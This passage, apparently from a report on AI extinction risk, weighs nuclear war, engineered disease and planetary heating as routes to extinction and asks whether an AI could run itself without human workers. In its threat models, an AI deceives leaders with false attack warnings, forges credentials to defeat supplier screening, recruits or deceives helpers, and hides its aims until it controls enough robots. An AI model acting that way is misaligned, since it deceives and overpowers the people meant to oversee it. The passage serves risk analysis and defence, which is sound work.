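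Screening by suppliers could make such a project much harder to hide. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the project with 10 knowing and 290 unwitting helpers had to place 20 suspicious orders, and that suppliers had a 5% chance of recognising and reporting each one. The chance that the project escaped exposure by either its helpers or its suppliers would fall from about 88% to 31%. If suppliers refused the orders without telling anyone, the AI could try again elsewhere, just as the Mythos 5 agent considered starting again under another name. Screening is therefore much more effective when suppliers report suspicious orders and tell one another about them.

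An AI with wide digital access could also attack the screening, for example by forging a customer's credentials or altering the records a supplier consults. Offline checks, such as visiting the customer's premises or talking to a scientist the supplier knows personally, would be harder to defeat.

Colleagues provide another check if more than one of them must approve a request. After AISI published its findings, security specialists warned against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). If two reviewers each miss one bad request in ten and judge independently, together they will miss only one in a hundred. They lose much of that benefit if both rely on the same forged document or ask the same AI whether the request is safe.

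## Nuclear weapons, disease and heating of the planet

An AI that had won over or deceived enough helpers would still need a way to kill people who can live without electricity or wages. RAND's researchers examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet. They reached a different conclusion about each, largely because they expected different numbers of people to survive.

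### Launching the weapons, or getting people to launch them

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, roughly 130 more than a year earlier according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). Only 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert.

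In his essay for Scientific American, Vermeer supposes that an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, which is too high. If an AI took over every launch system tomorrow, it could fire about 4,000 at most, and only about half of those at short notice. Even if nobody had ordered a nuclear war, crews would have to take the other 8,000 or so out of storage and mount them while one was under way.

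Taking over the launch systems would be very difficult. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that nuclear facilities are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the public internet. In the report that Scripps News carried, she gave the example of the Stuxnet worm, which somebody had to bring into the Iranian system on a USB drive. Stuxnet also shows that malware can cross an air gap, but it only had to damage machines that were already running, whereas a launch normally requires valid codes and several people acting together.

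RAND's study describes three ways AI could lead to nuclear war, according to The Sociable. A government could deliberately give AI a role in nuclear decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make them, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of nuclear systems if safeguards had weakened. The Los Angeles Times reports that the study found strict safeguards "at present" prevent AI from causing the use of nuclear weapons, but that this could change if AI joined the decision chain or gained unauthorised access.

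Deception is the most troubling of these because it does not require access to any weapon. RAND distinguishes between "soft" disinformation, such as messages that convince leaders an enemy is about to attack, and "hard" disinformation, such as false technical data. Keeping missile systems disconnected from outside networks gives little protection against either. Leaders use ordinary phones, read the news and listen to advisers, some of whom may ask an AI for its analysis.

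False warnings have occurred without any deception. In 1979 American screens showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had loaded a training exercise into the live system. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An AI could use the record of this incident to forge a more convincing attack. But to fool the United States, it would have to forge matching evidence from satellites and ground radar, because American officers compare the two.

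Such an error is becoming harder to correct. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, and SIPRI finds that some nuclear states lack direct communication with each other. Matt Korda, who co-wrote *World nuclear forces*, warns that leaders in increasingly authoritarian states may not receive accurate information during a crisis.

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) argue that using AI in, around or against nuclear weapons could make escalation more likely. They consider this much more dangerous than autonomous weapons such as armed drones, which they do not expect to cause a global catastrophe soon because producing enough of them would be expensive and difficult. However, they define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths, which could fall far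 short of extinction.

An AI that started a war by deception would also have little control over how people fought it. Officers would fire at the targets in their existing plans, which are mostly military sites, command centres and cities in enemy countries. No government plans to bomb remote communities such as fishing villages in the South Pacific. Russia and the United States hold about 83% of the usable warheads, so a war between them could be enormous, but the AI would need further deceptions to draw in the other seven nuclear-armed countries.

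### How many people a nuclear war could starve

Most deaths from a nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Burning cities and oil installations could send soot into the upper atmosphere, where rain does not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, causing a nuclear winter in which temperatures and rainfall would drop and harvests would fail in countries that had taken no part in the war.

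The best-known estimates come from a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports its finding that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) gives the study's full range as 0.26 to 5.3 billion people without enough food two years after the war. The result depends on how much soot rises, how the researchers do the calculation, and how people change their use of food, for example by eating food that households now throw away and half of the grain that now goes to livestock.

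Another group, Reisner and colleagues, predicts that the fires would produce less soot and spread it less widely, which would make the famine less severe. The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can test how a modern city would burn after a nuclear explosion. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a National Academies report requested by Congress, did not settle it. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes scientists as divided. The National Academies found the greatest uncertainty at the start and end of the process, in how much the fires would emit and how people would respond to the shortages. Errors at each stage carry over into the next, so precise estimates of the death toll deserve little trust.

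Damage to the ozone layer would kill far fewer people than explosions and famine. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* estimates more than 75,000 extra deaths in some cases.

### Why RAND still expects survivors

If the highest estimate is right and everyone without enough food died, about 3 billion of today's 8.3 billion people would remain, minus those killed in the explosions. This would be by far the worst disaster in history, but there would still be hundreds of thousands of times more survivors than the few thousand people who might be able to revive the species.

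Vermeer gives three reasons for expecting survivors even if the AI chose every target. The first is that the warheads could destroy only a small share of the Earth's land. If each of the 12,187 warheads flattened 100 square kilometres, which is more than most modern ones could, the total would be about 1.2 million square kilometres, or just under 1% of ice-free land. Well-aimed warheads might destroy most of the world's large cities, but they would miss well over a billion people in the countryside.

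Vermeer also argues that there are too few warheads to make all farmland radioactive. The National Academies did not assess fallout, but its radiation is known to weaken roughly tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion. After two weeks, it is about a thousandth as strong as it was after one hour. People downwind who stayed in a good shelter for those two weeks would avoid most of the dose. Many people in the southern hemisphere, far from the likely targets, might receive little radiation.

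His remaining reason is that he expects less soot than after the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, even if an AI exploded warheads over the places with the most fuel to burn. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some scholars think human populations would survive even an impact of that size, although others think it would threaten extinction.

Research on food suggests that some people would survive a nuclear winter, but doesn't prove it. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* looks at balanced diets for a nuclear winter with 150 million tonnes of soot, 30 times the amount in the mildest commonly studied case. The diets rely on "resilient foods", which people could produce with much less sunlight if enough industry, energy and trade survived. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* studies New Zealand and assumes that all its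 trade stops, even with Australia. A country with a small population and a lot of farmland could feed itself even if much of the world couldn't, and humanity would need only a few such places to avoid extinction.

RAND's study therefore found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* quotes its conclusion that "a single nuclear winter is unlikely to be an extinction risk", and calls this "hardly comforting". The conclusion isn't comforting, but it does answer the question RAND asked. An AI would also struggle to cause a second nuclear winter, because it would already have used many of the weapons, and the factories that could replace them would probably be in ruins.

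### A disease that reaches nearly everyone

RAND takes engineered disease more seriously. Vermeer writes that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens (organisms that cause disease) that would kill nearly 100% of the people it infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. His study, however, could not determine whether disease is a likely route to extinction, and concludes only that nobody can rule it out. "Plausible" therefore means only that extinction by this route is possible.

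An AI would need control of a laboratory, the right materials, and people or very capable robots to make and spread a pathogen. RAND thinks that various human groups could plausibly carry out an attack with a new pathogen in future, so an AI might join or deceive such a group instead of carrying out the attack itself. The disease would then cause most of the deaths without further instructions, whereas a robot army would need power and repairs for as long as it operated.

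Natural diseases are a poor guide to engineered ones, but they show why extinction is difficult. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that infection contributed to only 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, and that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of humanity. He knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

An epidemic usually ends before it has infected everybody, because infected people meet fewer and fewer others who can still catch the disease. In the simplest textbook model, the share of the population that is eventually infected, *z*, satisfies

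*z* = 1 − e^(−*Rz*),

where *R* is the number of people whom each infected person would infect if nobody were immune. When *R* is 3, the solution is about 94%. The other 6% would be about 500 million people, and they would escape infection through luck alone. The model assumes that everyone mixes at random and that nobody changes their behaviour. Real people would stay at home, close borders and avoid strangers, and more of them would escape.

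The disease might also kill a smaller share of the people it infected than its designer intended, because immune systems differ and pathogens change as they spread. Nobody could measure in advance how a pathogen would behave in billions of people. A disease meant to kill 99.99% of those infected might kill 90%, and the AI would find out too late to correct the design.

### Whether isolation would hold

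Vermeer regards isolated communities as the main obstacle to extinction by disease. When influenza reached the Pacific in 1918, the governor of American Samoa heard about it by radio and imposed a strict quarantine. Nobody there died of it. In neighbouring Western Samoa, where the authorities let an infected ship dock, more than a fifth of the population died. The people of the two territories were closely related and lived much the same way, so the quarantine probably explains most of the difference.

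But the governor could act only because he had a warning. RAND's later report *Physical Approaches to Civilian Defense* looks at the problem from the defender's side and considers three types of catastrophic pathogen. A community that wants to isolate itself would have to meet very different requirements for each type.

| Type of pathogen | How it spreads | What this means for isolation |
|---|---|---|
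| "Fast" | Rapidly from person to person | People would notice it early, and remote places might have time to close themselves off |
| "Silent" | Widely, before symptoms appear | A community might already be infected when it closed its borders |
| "Saturating" | Through the environment, where it multiplies | Distance from other people might not be enough, and crops and animals would also be in danger |

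A "saturating" pathogen would be the most serious challenge to the claim that isolated people would survive, but it is also the most speculative of the three because nobody has seen an organism do this on a global scale. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that in 2024 leading biologists called for a halt to one line of research because they feared something similar.

The defences RAND examined do not depend on identifying the disease. They include highly protective respirators, equipment that cleans the air, networks that can detect an unknown pathogen, and buildings that serve as safe zones. RAND mainly wanted to protect workers who keep essential services going. The same equipment could protect enough people to prevent extinction.

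If some communities survived, the AI would have to find and kill them some other way, or wait for them to contact the outside world. RAND doubts that it could do either, since most of the infrastructure it runs on would "almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

Specialists disagree widely about the overall danger from engineered pathogens. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one paper that calls the likelihood of extinction caused mainly by such a pathogen "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk at 1 in 30 over the coming century. The estimates may differ partly because Ord counts other outcomes besides extinction. Neither is based on a record of similar events, because no such record exists.

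### What happens in the laboratory

Eric Xing, the machine learning professor who credits supply controls with keeping chemical weapons rare, also doubts that a good design would be enough to make a virus. He told CNN that it is like building with Lego without instructions, because the pieces don't assemble themselves and conditions such as order and temperature have to be right. He thinks an attempt would be more likely to fail than work, since otherwise designing drugs would be easy.

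Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that a self-improving AI might not need to dupe a human, because it could make its own organisms in an automated laboratory. This would remove the problem of unskilled people doing the lab work, but experiments would still fail, and the AI would still need time and supplies. Xing's objection is strong against the view that a dangerous design is as good as a weapon, but weaker against an AI that could run thousands of experiments or direct scientists who already have the practical skills.

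The best evidence on whether AI gives people such skills comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use large language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

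| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups' results on the core tasks differed by only one person, which is no evidence that AI made people worse. The difference in growing cells narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but met it when Hong and colleagues counted only the participants who had attended nearly every session. People with AI were also more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The most likely reading is that AI gave a modest benefit, but the data are also consistent with no benefit.

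Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, far higher than the trial found. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that a novice could not easily spot. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of it. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

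The trial provides little evidence about a superintelligence. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. The participants were novices, while an AI looking for helpers would presumably choose experienced people. But the trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or combine their work into a complete project. The trial does support Xing's general point that knowing about biology is different from being able to do it, since the same models had done very well in written tests.

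AI companies have still taken precautions in case their models could help. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. The trial doesn't show that these decisions were wrong, because a company has good reason to prepare before the evidence is conclusive.

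According to the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had blocked a request for help with a research proposal to make a virus progressively more harmful. Anthropic acknowledged that such work could also lead to better vaccines and treatments. The case shows that somebody wanted this kind of help, but not how good the help would have been or what the person intended to do with it.

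### Heating the planet until nowhere is habitable

RAND's researchers do not expect ordinary climate change to cause extinction, even if an AI sped it up. People could move towards the poles. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a similar view from Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill, but also cites Kemp and colleagues, who argue that researchers have neglected the worst possible outcomes.

Some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as the same mass of carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable for humans. That is less than the world's annual plastic production. The gases would kill people through heat and hunger. Above a certain combination of heat and humidity, sweat no longer cools the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade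 will die within hours. Crops and livestock would fail in many places before conditions became that severe.

Heating the planet is the case that RAND's study calls "a true extinction threat", because isolation would not protect people from a hotter atmosphere. A village that had closed itself off from a pandemic would warm up like everywhere else, even if the AI did not know it existed.

A rough calculation suggests that the claim needs some further support. Suppose that the gases trapped 20,000 times as much heat per tonne as carbon dioxide over a century, which is near the top of the known range, and that somebody released 300 million tonnes:

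300 million × 20,000 = 6 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

This is about 150 years of emissions at the present rate. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) estimates that each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, which implies a little under 3°C of extra warming. This figure is too low, because the IPCC's estimate is meant for carbon dioxide and these gases would keep trapping heat long after the century ended. But even two or three times as much warming would probably leave some cool places near the poles.

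Emptying those places as well would take a larger release or strong feedbacks, in which warming causes further warming. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a possible example from a climate model. If carbon dioxide reached about three times its present level, a type of low cloud that cools the planet could break up, adding another 8°C, although the modellers stressed how uncertain this was. RAND may well be right that enough of these gases would make the Earth uninhabitable, but the amount needed depends on how the climate behaves under conditions that nobody has observed.

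### Why the factories would be hard to hide

According to RAND, an AI carrying out this plan would have to organise chemical manufacturing on a very large scale and hide its purpose, its actions and their effects. A government could do the same without AI.

The world now makes roughly 10,000 tonnes a year of the strongest of these gases. Making 300 million tonnes in 30 years would require 10 million tonnes a year, about a thousand times as much. The AI would need new mines, chemical plants, railways and power stations, and tens of thousands of people to build and run them. It could give the workers a false explanation, but inspectors, customers and competitors would want to know where the product was going.

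If the plants released the gas as they made it, scientists would find it in the air. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of a banned industrial chemical had been rising since about 2012 by roughly 13,000 tonnes a year. Others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities acted. That amount is about 0.1% of the yearly production this plan would need. Scientists took several years to notice the increase, and a similar delay would matter in a fast plan but much less in one lasting decades.

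An AI might instead store the gas and release it all at once, as in the scenario in RAND's study. The largest oil tankers carry about 300,000 tonnes each, so 300 million tonnes would fill a thousand of them, roughly the number in service worldwide. Hiding that much gas would probably be harder than making it.

Secrecy would matter much less if the AI already ruled, openly or through a government it controlled. It could then build the factories in public and claim they were for something else, or forbid people to ask about them.

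### Speed, visibility and the people left over

| | Nuclear war | Engineered disease | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an AI would have to control | Launch systems, or the beliefs of a few leaders | A laboratory, materials, and people or robots to do the work | A huge chemical industry |
| Time from attack to most deaths | Hours for the explosions, years for the famine | Probably weeks to years | Decades |
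| Warning beforehand | Possibly none | Possibly little, if suppliers and colleagues notice nothing | Years, from factories or from the air |
| Likely survivors | Hundreds of millions or more | Isolated and resistant people | Possibly none, if the heating is extreme enough |
| Follow-up needed | A great deal | Finding the last communities | Little, except to stop people from interfering |
| RAND's verdict | No plausible route to extinction | Cannot be ruled out | A true threat, but the role of AI is unclear |

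None of the three methods does well in every row of the table. A nuclear war could begin before anyone had time to prevent it, but it would leave far too many survivors to cause extinction. Heating might leave nobody alive, but it would give governments decades to find and destroy the factories. Disease could start small and in secret, which is probably why so many accounts of extinction by AI rely on it, but it would still not reach the last communities.

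An AI might combine methods to make up for the weaknesses of each. RAND's study suggests that a disease might not have to remain more than 99% lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres. But starting a nuclear war first would stop most air travel, as a blackout would, and so slow the spread of the disease. If the AI waited until the disease had killed most people, many of the crews who maintain and launch the missiles would be dead.

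The effects of the disease and a nuclear war also can't be multiplied as if they were independent, because many of the same people would be likely to escape both. A disease that spared one person in 10,000 would leave 830,000 people. If a nuclear war killed 90% of people regardless of where they lived, only 83,000 of those would remain. But the people most likely to escape the disease would live on remote islands, in mountain valleys or in the far north, places that nobody would have much reason to bomb. Most of the 830,000 might therefore survive the war as well, and their main problem would be growing enough food under a darkened sky.

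## Whether an AI could keep running without people

An AI that set out to kill everyone might stop working before the last people died, because its computers need electricity and the people who supply it would be among the victims. No current system comes close to self-sufficiency, the ability to keep its power, chips and machines working without human labour.

### What a data centre needs over a day, a year and a decade

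A large data centre needs few people inside it on an ordinary day. Most of the people it depends on work somewhere else.

| Period | What has to happen | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| A day | Power stations match supply to demand, and pumps and fans carry away heat | Grid controllers, plant operators, fuel suppliers |
| A year | Failed chips, fans and pumps need replacing, and storm damage to power lines needs repair | Technicians, line crews, parts makers, drivers |
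| A decade | Nearly all the chips need replacing, along with batteries and much of the cooling equipment | Chip factories, their suppliers, miners, builders |

If everyone died tonight, diesel generators would keep most data centres running for a day or two after the grid failed. Some hydroelectric plants might run unattended for weeks, but nobody would repair the power lines when they broke.

Chips would run out much more slowly than power. During 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, of which faulty chips caused 148. At that rate, about 6% of the chips would develop a fault each year. Software restarted training after nearly every interruption, but it could not replace faulty chips. The research group AI Impacts estimates that such chips last five to seven years.

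Making new chips takes a long chain of industries. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra lists some of the steps: mining very pure quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching circuits onto the wafers with lithography machines, and putting up buildings and power stations for the finished chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, her debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. She wants someone to map the chain and track how that number changes.

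### The argument that killing everyone would be suicide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could look like everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts replies that the AI would probably lose too, because killing the people who run the grid and make the chips would destroy the system that keeps it running.

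A capable enough AI might work out how to do all these jobs itself, but it would not know whether it had mastered them until it tried. Much of the knowledge involved in making advanced chips is not written down. Engineers learned it through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have found it hard to copy. Robots with perfect hands would still need this knowledge, in the same way that a person with steady hands still has to learn how to repair a watch. An AI that killed everyone before trying the work would risk being unable to keep itself running.

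An AI could test the systems it would need to run without people beforehand, but AI Impacts thinks this would be much easier to detect than a lie about the AI's aims. A semiconductor factory is hard to overlook, but people might not be alarmed by one they had asked for. Chip companies already want to automate more of their work, so an AI could get years of practice as part of an ordinary commercial project.

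Lee also doubts that an AI could pick up the missing knowledge quickly. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies would already have trained AI systems in much of this work because it is profitable, and that a more capable AI could learn the rest by reading and experimenting, though badly at first.

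A reader of the AI Impacts essay complained that it doesn't try to solve the AI's problems from the AI's point of view, and so misses some obvious partial solutions. One would be to use the equipment people left behind. If the AI ran only a tenth of the world's AI chips at a time, and each chip lasted six years in use and kept well in storage, the supply would last about 60 years. The AI could also generate its own power instead of relying on the grid. A 100-megawatt data centre would need about nine square kilometres of solar panels at the yield of American solar farms, plus batteries for the night. Panels commonly work for 25 years or more.

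Sixty years is a generous estimate, because electronics and batteries deteriorate even in storage. The AI would also need robots that could find, move and install the spares. But maintaining a few sites is far easier than rebuilding the chip industry, and the AI would have decades to learn the rest.

### Lasting long enough to finish the killing

RAND requires self-sufficiency for a more immediate reason. As Vermeer notes in Scientific American, the AI would still have to reach survivors after society had started to collapse. If a disease killed 99% of humanity, a power station with 100 staff would have one left on average, and that person would probably have gone home. The AI would have to search for survivors with whatever machines it could still power.

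Outlasting the human survivors is a less demanding requirement than the one AI Impacts sets. To pursue its goals forever, an AI would have to be able to replace everything it uses. An AI that only had to outlast the survivors might manage with stored parts and a few solar farms, if it had suitable robots.

Some methods would not require the AI to keep running. Powerful greenhouse gases would continue to heat the planet after the AI that released them had shut down, and a pathogen that multiplied in soil or water might continue to kill people. RAND's condition therefore seems too strict for these methods, though it holds for any plan that involves hunting people down.

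The same distinction matters for an AI that does not care whether it survives. AI Impacts limits its argument to systems with long-term goals, and acknowledges that some humans have chosen to die in order to kill others. It adds that an AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seize resources and kill everyone. That is probably true of an AI acting for itself, but less so of one that a group like Aum Shinrikyo had instructed to cause extinction. Such an AI could ignore the danger to itself, but it would still fail if it shut down while people were alive, unless its method could kill the survivors without it.

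### Waiting, or keeping some people at work

An AI that did want to survive could wait, behaving well until people had given it enough machines, as Karnofsky suggests. The Existential Risk Observatory argues in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI that had taken control could keep it for billions of years. Waiting would be riskier before the AI had control, because people might discover its aims or build other AI systems that opposed it.

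An AI could also keep some people alive to do the work. AI Impacts doubts that an AI could persuade or enslave everyone with the relevant skills, because those people are spread around the world and it could not choose only the ones who were easiest to persuade. Cotra thinks an AI might not need experts, because it could give unskilled workers cameras and earpieces and tell them what to do. She suggests that a thousand such people, working alongside millions of robots, might one day be enough.

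Lee accepts that this could work at least a decade before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people. Robots might do 99% of a job and still need somebody nearby for the rest. If a mine in Chile produces something essential, somebody has to be at that mine. Other people would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables, and the workers could not all live in one place.

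If Lee is right, the result would be disempowerment rather than extinction, because tens of millions of people would still be alive. Even Cotra's much smaller workforce would be close in size to the few thousand people Vermeer estimates could revive the species. An AI that depended on 10,000 workers would be keeping a viable human population alive, as long as those workers could have children. It could complete the extinction only after it no longer needed them.

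### Turchin's case for robots without nanotechnology

Many accounts of extinction by AI avoid the need for human workers by assuming that the AI invents nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves and build things atom by atom. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, the futurist Alexey Turchin explains why this idea is attractive. Such machines could multiply unseen within weeks, strike everyone at once, replace human labour and provide better computers than today's chips. But many people doubt that this kind of nanotechnology is possible, and many also doubt that superintelligence is, so a scenario that requires both will seem very unlikely to them.

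Turchin therefore imagines a world in which neither can exist, and asks whether an AI could still kill everyone. He thinks it could, using the plan mentioned earlier, in which it secretly takes over one country and has robots build more robots there. Some would be humanoid, mainly to operate machinery designed for people. The AI would put as much as possible underground, and chip factories would be the hardest part. It would then attack the rest of the world with several kinds of weapon at once and use drones against the survivors.

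Most of the plan depends on the robots. Turchin argues that an AI would need them to kill everyone and keep running. Without them, it could either kill everyone and itself or rule over living people. He also admits that other countries could see conventional factories and might attack before the AI had finished. For this reason, he thinks the robot economy would need hidden data centres that could survive retaliation, and would have to grow to roughly the size of the present world economy.

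He suggests that all this might take about a year, which seems far too short. If the country started with 5% of world output, its economy would have to grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings. To do that in a year, it would have to double about every 12 weeks.

### From a million robots to a billion

Doubling can still produce very large numbers within a few years. Suppose that an AI controls one million robots capable of most manual work, including building more robots. After ten doublings it would have

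1,000,000 × 2^10 = 1,024,000,000,

or about one billion. At one doubling a year this would take ten years, and at two a year it would take five. If the robots worked around the clock, a billion of them could put in more hours than the world's entire human workforce.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Reaching a million would take six doublings. Factories would also have to replace robots that wore out. If half of the robots broke beyond repair each year, doubling the total in a year would require 1.5 new robots for every existing one, instead of one.

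Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast an economy could double if machines did all the work. He uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, along with figures for the equipment each one holds, to calculate the fastest growth possible if the economy makes its own robot workers and reinvests everything it produces. The economy would double in about a year, or in 20 months if half of the output went to consumption. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he lowers his central estimate to between four and eight months, because an economy without human workers could use different production methods. At that rate, the 20-fold growth in Turchin's scenario would take about one and a half to three years.

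These figures are for an economy that already has the right mixture of factories. Starting from today's mixture, Binder expects total production to take several years to double, and electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. He also assumes that an AI already exists that can do all the intellectual work people do and operate robots competently.

**Materials and parts.** *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* argues that ore is unlikely to slow growth much, because mining is a small part of the economy and manufacturers could substitute one metal for another. Oil would run short by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. Denain and Rivière identify a nearer-term obstacle, the supply of precision gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Existing factories make enough for only about 500,000 humanoid robots a year, even if no other industry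 used any. New robot factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in Western countries.

Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, manufacturers could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They assume that ordinary human engineers and managers are in charge, and do not model robots building robots. On their figures, there could be a million capable robots by about 2030. Ten doublings would then take the total to a billion between 2035 and 2040.

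**Energy.** The figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* imply that, with present technology, an economy that ran on solar power would take at least about 17 months to double, mainly because solar power takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace itself. Fossil fuels would allow faster growth but would cause enormous emissions. Binder thinks that very light solar panels, designed to last a year instead of 25, could allow energy production to double within weeks. These panels would need abundant robot labour and some technology that nobody has yet used on a large scale.

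**Chips.** Binder does not expect chip production to hold back growth, because chip factories are a small share of the equipment an economy needs. One commenter on his work thought that money might not be enough to speed up such a complicated industry, and that a shortage might appear only after several doublings. Another pointed out that older types of chip would be much easier to mass-produce than the most advanced ones. An AI could run on these older types, though more slowly and with more electricity.

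Binder argues that a few tasks that only people can do would hardly slow economic growth. If one task in 20 still needed humans, workers released from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow 20-fold before there was a shortage of labour. This is a good argument about growth, but those tasks matter far more for extinction, because an economy that still needs people for one task in 20 will stop if they die, even if it has grown 20-fold. Rapid growth would therefore give an AI a great deal of power without making it self-sufficient.

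### What robots can do in late 2026

Denain and Rivière report that most humanoid robots can do little useful work, and that customers buy them mainly for research or marketing. Cotra thinks the main problem is poor control, while Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also a problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. Recent experiments give some support to Cotra's view.

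In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 control of a real robot arm with a simple gripper and three cameras. They did not train the model for the tasks or give it ready-made movements. It succeeded in 104 of 108 trials of 12 tabletop tasks, such as nesting cups and sorting tools. Two leading models built for robots succeeded in 49 and 30. The comparison is slightly unfair to those two models, because Opus could restart the arm after a collision, while a similar fault ended the trial for them.

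Better control greatly improved results on the same robot. On 120 simulated tasks, Opus 5.5 succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 35% for the older Opus 4.5 in the same setup. But the model was slow. Successful trials on the real arm took 280 seconds on average, and the model spent 211 of them working out what to do. Lining up four cubes with a spatula took ten minutes. Bagherieh and colleagues call the method "not yet practical" but expect it to become faster.

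Success rates were much lower in other tests. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 76 of 182 manipulation tests. In a separate task, finding a target and sitting on it, Gemini 4 Argon got within 20 centimetres and tried to sit down in seven of eight attempts, but never succeeded.

In the simulated tests of *X2Real* (2026), the robot-specific models often completed part of a task without finishing it. One of them succeeded less than 5% of the time overall, and success rates were often close to zero on tasks such as plugging in a charger and driving a screw. Replacing a failed power supply in a data centre involves much the same actions. These tests did not include the stronger general-purpose models, which might do better.

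Practice also helps. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) created 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots because robot models were still unreliable outside controlled conditions. Bagherieh and colleagues' system succeeded in 26% of attempts at these tasks without practice, and in 84% after practising each task and keeping notes. An AI can therefore learn some physical skills by trial and error, as Cotra expects. The low score without practice supports AI Impacts' warning about untested skills.

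In January 2026 Cotra wrote that AI could be fully self-sufficient within five years and that it was more likely than not within ten. Her definition requires that the AI systems be able to go on multiplying indefinitely after every human has died. Lee puts the chance of AI becoming self-sufficient within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it will never happen.

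Part of his doubt comes from the small delivery robots he saw at an American university six years before the debate. They worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere, but they are still not common, perhaps because they need too much maintenance to make much money. He expects a similar delay between a humanoid that works in a demonstration and one that can work for years at a reasonable cost. The experiments with robot arms lasted only minutes each, so they give little evidence of how long a robot could work before somebody had to repair it.

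## The argument from a gap in intelligence

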